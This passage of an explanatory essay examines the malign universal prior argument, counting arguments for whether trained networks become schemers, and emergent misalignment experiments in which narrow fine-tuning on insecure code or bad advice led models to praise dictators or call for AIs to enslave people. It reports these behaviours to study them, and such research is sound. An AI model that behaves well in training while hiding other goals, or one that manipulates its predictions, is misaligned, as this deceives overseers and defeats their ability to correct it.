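Xu estimates how short such a program could be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. On a favourable machine, the rule takes about 4 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to life perhaps 8, and instructions for which cell to read and how often about 2. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then cheats is no longer for the cheating, because the inhabitants decide to cheat and nobody has to write that into the program.

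The malign program also competes with an honest one that simulates our own universe and reads off the camera. Both must single out this camera from everything else that exists. The malign program can do this in fewer bits because its inhabitants can ignore places where nobody bases an important decision on the right version of the universal prior. Xu guesses that they would care about between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand, which together saves 30 to 40 bits. But the malign program also needs 128 bits to specify the inhabitants' world. If nothing else differs, it is about 90 bits longer than the honest program, so the odds against it are around 2⁹⁰ to 1.

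The odds depend on the difference between the two programs' lengths, so 90 extra bits count just as heavily in a long program as in a short one. Specifying a world therefore still lowers a program's odds, even though it takes few bits compared with the observations behind a real decision, which Xu points out would contain at least a million bytes of information. For the argument to succeed, the inhabitants' program must more than make up for its extra bits by being shorter elsewhere, perhaps because the chosen machine makes our physics hard to describe and theirs easy. Nobody knows these quantities well enough to say which program would have the better odds.

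Critics also doubt that the inhabitants could know where to write, since nothing in their world shows which cells the program reads. Xu replies that the inhabitants could rank the simplest ways of reading their universe and send the same message through many of them.

Even if malign programs start with more weight than honest ones, Solomonoff's guarantee limits how often they can mislead the predictor. Suppose that together they have a million times the weight of a perfectly accurate honest program. The predictor's total log loss is then at most about 20 bits, so it can assign the actual outcome a probability below one half at most about 20 times. A single false prediction could still do great harm if it led to an irreversible decision. The guarantee fails in a world that reacts to the predictions, as in Putnam's argument.

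### What survives limits on time and memory?

The literal argument does not apply to trained networks because it requires simulating universes, which they cannot do. A model with a trillion weights does only a few trillion additions and multiplications for each symbol it processes, and its memory is far too small to hold a world in which life could evolve.

Speed priors, which give slow programs less weight, fall between the two cases. Schmidhuber's (2002) version penalizes a world by about 100 bits if it runs for 10³⁰ steps before its inhabitants can predict anything. Xu thinks this penalty might be enough for programs that do the task directly to outweigh such a world, but that a world with very fast inhabitants could still outweigh them.

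Evan Hubinger, who led the work on mesa-optimisation, argued that even fast programs might be malign, because a program that is fast overall can contain a part that wastes time. Suppose one program searches for 1,000 steps and finds a network that answers in 50, while another searches for 2,000 steps and finds a network that answers in 10. The first program is faster in total, so a speed prior gives it more weight, even though its network uses 40 more steps than it needs. The network could in principle use those steps to pursue some other aim.

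Other writers think the danger never depended on Solomonoff induction. A reviewer commenting on Xu's essay argues that an AI is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and is intelligent enough to reason about who might be simulating it. The reviewer illustrates this with a story about a powerful being summoned to save a strange world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid, concludes that simulators are the best explanation, and starts serving them. Another commenter replied that they could not imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument of that kind.

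David Matolcsi (2024) reaches a similar view in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. An AI that people consult before a pivotal decision could reason that simulations containing only itself and its observations take little compute, so it is probably in one. Whoever made the simulation could then influence its predictions. A language model could follow this reasoning without simulating anything. But whether the argument would persuade it depends on how the model reasons, not on the length of programs, and people can investigate that by giving it the argument.

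In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the original argument more seriously than before because Solomonoff induction has no bias towards hypotheses in which a predictor computes its observations. We know that anything making inferences about our universe is part of it, so the lack of this bias looks like a mistake that someone could exploit. Wyeth still has many reservations. A discussion of *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* raises another difficulty, which is that the inhabitants would have to understand the predictor well enough to control it while using far less computation than it does. One participant doubted that such a gap exists, and another replied that such gaps are common because different algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency.

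### Counting schemers

Christiano also applied roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks and concluded, according to Xu, that networks are likely to generalise catastrophically. Better-known arguments about networks are about the goals that training might produce, and don't involve simulated worlds. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue some other goal later. If a schemer and an honest model both behave perfectly in training, they get the same loss.

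*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of the argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to draw an X. Joe Carlsmith used a cautious version in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, whereas a model that is not a schemer needs a much more specific kind of goal. He did not claim to have counted either group, but he thought the many ways of being a schemer were a reason to take the possibility seriously.

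Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) relies more on simplicity. A network with the intended goal has to encode something complicated that people want, or identify it precisely within its model of the world. A schemer can have a very simple goal and work out from its knowledge of training that it should behave well for now. But Hubinger adds that a schemer has to do this extra reasoning, so pressure on a network to be fast should count against scheming.

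Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. Suppose a network learns the right labels for 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. 2⁶⁴ functions fit those labels, and only about one in 220 billion of them gets at least 58 of the other 64 right. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost never generalise well, yet networks often do. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate slot that could hold any one of many goals. The Sokoban network supports this doubt, since its preference for targets is built into the way it finds routes.

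Defenders answer that nobody should give every function equal weight. Functions that generalise well tend to be simple, so a prior that favours simple functions predicts generalisation, and it might still favour schemers. Defenders also reply that engineers avoid overfitting today because they have spent years learning how, and that they have no such experience with scheming. In giving either reply, defenders concede that the number of possible goals is not enough by itself to show whether a trained network will scheme.

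The conclusion can reverse depending on whether simplicity is measured by description length or by how many bits' worth of weights a solution fixes. Suppose one intended goal and 1,024 ulterior goals all lead to perfect behaviour in training. The intended goal takes 40 bits to describe. Each ulterior goal takes 30 bits, plus 25 for the reasoning that leads a schemer with that goal to behave well. In the network, however, that reasoning uses existing planning circuits, so each schemer fixes slightly fewer bits' worth of weights than the honest solution with the intended goal.

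| Measure | Intended goal | Each ulterior goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | 1 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 for a schemer |
| Description length | 40 bits | 55 bits | 32 to 1 for the intended goal |
| Volume of weights | 300 bits | 295 bits | 32,768 to 1 for a schemer |

These numbers are invented, and different ones could change the result. If the intended goal fixed only 280 bits' worth of weights, for instance, volume would favour it by 32 to 1. A bare count of goals also depends on how finely we divide them. Splitting "make paperclips" into two goals, one for each of two colours, raises the count without changing any network. Volume avoids this problem because dividing a region of weights in two doesn't change its total size. But nobody has measured the volume of weights that corresponds to scheming, and gradient descent may not find the largest region.

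### A narrow lesson that spreads

Researchers cannot yet list the goals of a large model, so they have no direct test of these arguments. The nearest thing to a test is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident and reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes, which the user had not asked for and the answers did not mention. When they then asked the model unrelated questions, it sometimes praised violent dictators or said that AIs should enslave people. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. This misalignment did not appear when the user in the training requests asked for insecure code for a class.

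The result bears on simplicity because the training data fit both a narrow rule, "give harmful answers about code", and a broad one, "give harmful answers". If specifying the subject takes 8 extra bits, a prior based on description length favours the broad rule by 256 to 1. The result is much weaker evidence about scheming, because these models are openly hostile and became so through training that rewarded bad behaviour, whereas a schemer would emerge from training that rewards good behaviour.

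In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with new datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues then looked for its cause in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They froze the model's weights and trained only small additions to nine of its layers. Each addition was of the simplest kind, which reads one direction in the layer's activations and writes to another.

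Soligo and colleagues also extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of misaligned models, and could make a model more or less misaligned by adding or removing it. Models trained on different datasets had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). This suggested that models learn the same broad solution from different narrow datasets.

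### Is the broad solution simpler?

In a 2026 paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, the same group compared the broad solution with a narrow one. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the group found the broad solution much easier to achieve, as judged by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights fits the data well, and stable if the fit survives disturbances to those weights.

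A stable solution should have a larger volume of weights around it, and therefore a lower local learning coefficient. According to *Patterning* (2026), a Bayesian learner favours solutions with a lower coefficient when their losses are equal. The comparison is therefore some evidence that the kind of bias singular learning theory describes helps misalignment to spread. It is weaker evidence about program length, because the change to the weights starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of human text. A solution can be efficient because that model already contains most of what the solution needs.

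Zhang and colleagues tried to find a less harmful solution by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice while repeatedly raising and lowering the size of the training steps, which can move a network from one solution to another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions than the other. The differences they found were small, and shrank as they tested the models on more questions.

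This fits the idea that a narrow solution is hard to reach. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may all have reached the same solution, or different ones that cause the same problem. They also tried only a few kinds of schedule, none of which directly rewarded the model for staying harmless outside finance.

### Explanations from earlier training

Several rival explanations appeal to what the model learned before fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues trace the effect to features in the model's activations that represent malicious characters. They could control the misbehaviour through these features, and they found emergent misalignment in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning too. On this account, pretraining on human text teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning on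 insecure code makes it more likely to imitate the malicious ones.

A Bayesian calculation shows how this might work. Suppose one writer in a hundred is malicious, and that malicious writers put an unrequested security hole in half of their answers, while other writers do so in one answer in a thousand. One such answer makes the odds about 5 to 1 that the writer is malicious, and a second raises them to about 2,500 to 1. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of writer would supply it, so the answers would not be evidence of malice. This matches Betley and colleagues' comparison and fits Anthropic's finding that telling a model that cheating was acceptable removed most of its wider misbehaviour.

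Forgetting is another possible cause. Companies train models to be helpful and harmless after pretraining, and further training of any kind may partly undo this. Zhang and colleagues looked for traces of the original pretrained models by comparing their harmlessness scores with those of the fine-tuned models on each question. The correlation averaged about 0.3 on the two larger sets of questions, so the pretrained model accounts for only a small part of the variation. Activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of that variation.

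If forgetting contributes, harmless data should also cause some misalignment, and it does. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment with models trained on two sets of odd but harmless preferences, one about taste in art and music and the other scatological. On Betley's questions, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) were misaligned after training on the first set, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5 per cent) after training on the second. An earlier experiment with malicious code gave 4.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum and found that even the highest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated ones caused more. These results are hard to explain if the model infers a general rule of doing harm, because the harmless datasets contained no examples of harm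 to generalise from.

### Can the spread be predicted?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 real user prompts. They measured how far each prompt's activations in the model before fine-tuning were from the average for the training data. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell with distance. For the models before fine-tuning, it averaged only −0.07.

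The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the layer that gave the best result for each model. Li and colleagues show that the pattern holds across many layers. But when they paraphrased Betley's questions or added random tokens to them, distance did not predict the changes in the answers' harmfulness, which could be large. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but it can't be calculated before fine-tuning the model.

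The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code that returns the same advice, and turned insecure code into conversations that recommend it. Examples that looked like requests for advice caused much more misalignment than code with the same content. Switching from advice to code lowered the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. A theory about the length of the rule "give harmful answers" does not predict this, because the rule is the same in both formats.

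The shared misalignment direction also depends on format. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. When Li and colleagues instead removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, its misaligned answers rose to 15.3 per cent. So at least some narrow training tasks lead to different broad solutions.

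Li and colleagues also reject the persona explanation, because models that they told to be evil showed no consistent relation between harmfulness and distance. That is true on average, but the results vary widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 for the instructed model and −0.65 for the fine-tuned one. An instruction to be evil may also produce a different persona from the one a model infers from bad code, so this comparison does not rule out the persona explanation.

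Other studies cast doubt on how well researchers have measured the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, but that most of the apparent cure was due to differences in response length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and 13 datasets for eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. If so, "the broad solution" may be several solutions, and a theory that predicts only the overall rate would not predict which failure occurs.

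### Prediction and hindsight

The universal prior contributed very little to the discovery. Turner and colleagues mention a pre-publication survey in which experts considered the result highly unexpected. If the result followed from a preference for short programs, experts had not drawn that conclusion.

The explanation from simplicity is also too flexible in hindsight. If GPT-4o had stayed harmless outside programming, a theorist could have said that the shortest change to a well-behaved model is to alter only one habit. Which change is shorter depends on what the model already contains and on the code used to describe it. Ebtekar and colleagues' idea of accessible information allows for this in principle, because it measures length relative to what a learner already has. But nobody has used it to calculate which of two fine-tuning datasets would cause more misalignment.

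Efficiency and stability are better candidates for a real theory because researchers can measure both. So far, though, they have done so by training a broad and a narrow solution and comparing the two. They can measure Li and colleagues' distance before fine-tuning, and it is based on the ordinary idea that a network treats similar inputs similarly.

A fair test would separate the effect of simplicity from that of similarity. Researchers could write two datasets that are equally similar to the test prompts. In the first, the broad rule would be much simpler than the narrow one, while in the second the two rules would be about equally simple. The researchers would have to choose a measure of simplicity and publish its predictions before training. If the first dataset led to much broader misalignment than the second across several kinds of model, simplicity would have predicted a difference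 that similarity could not.
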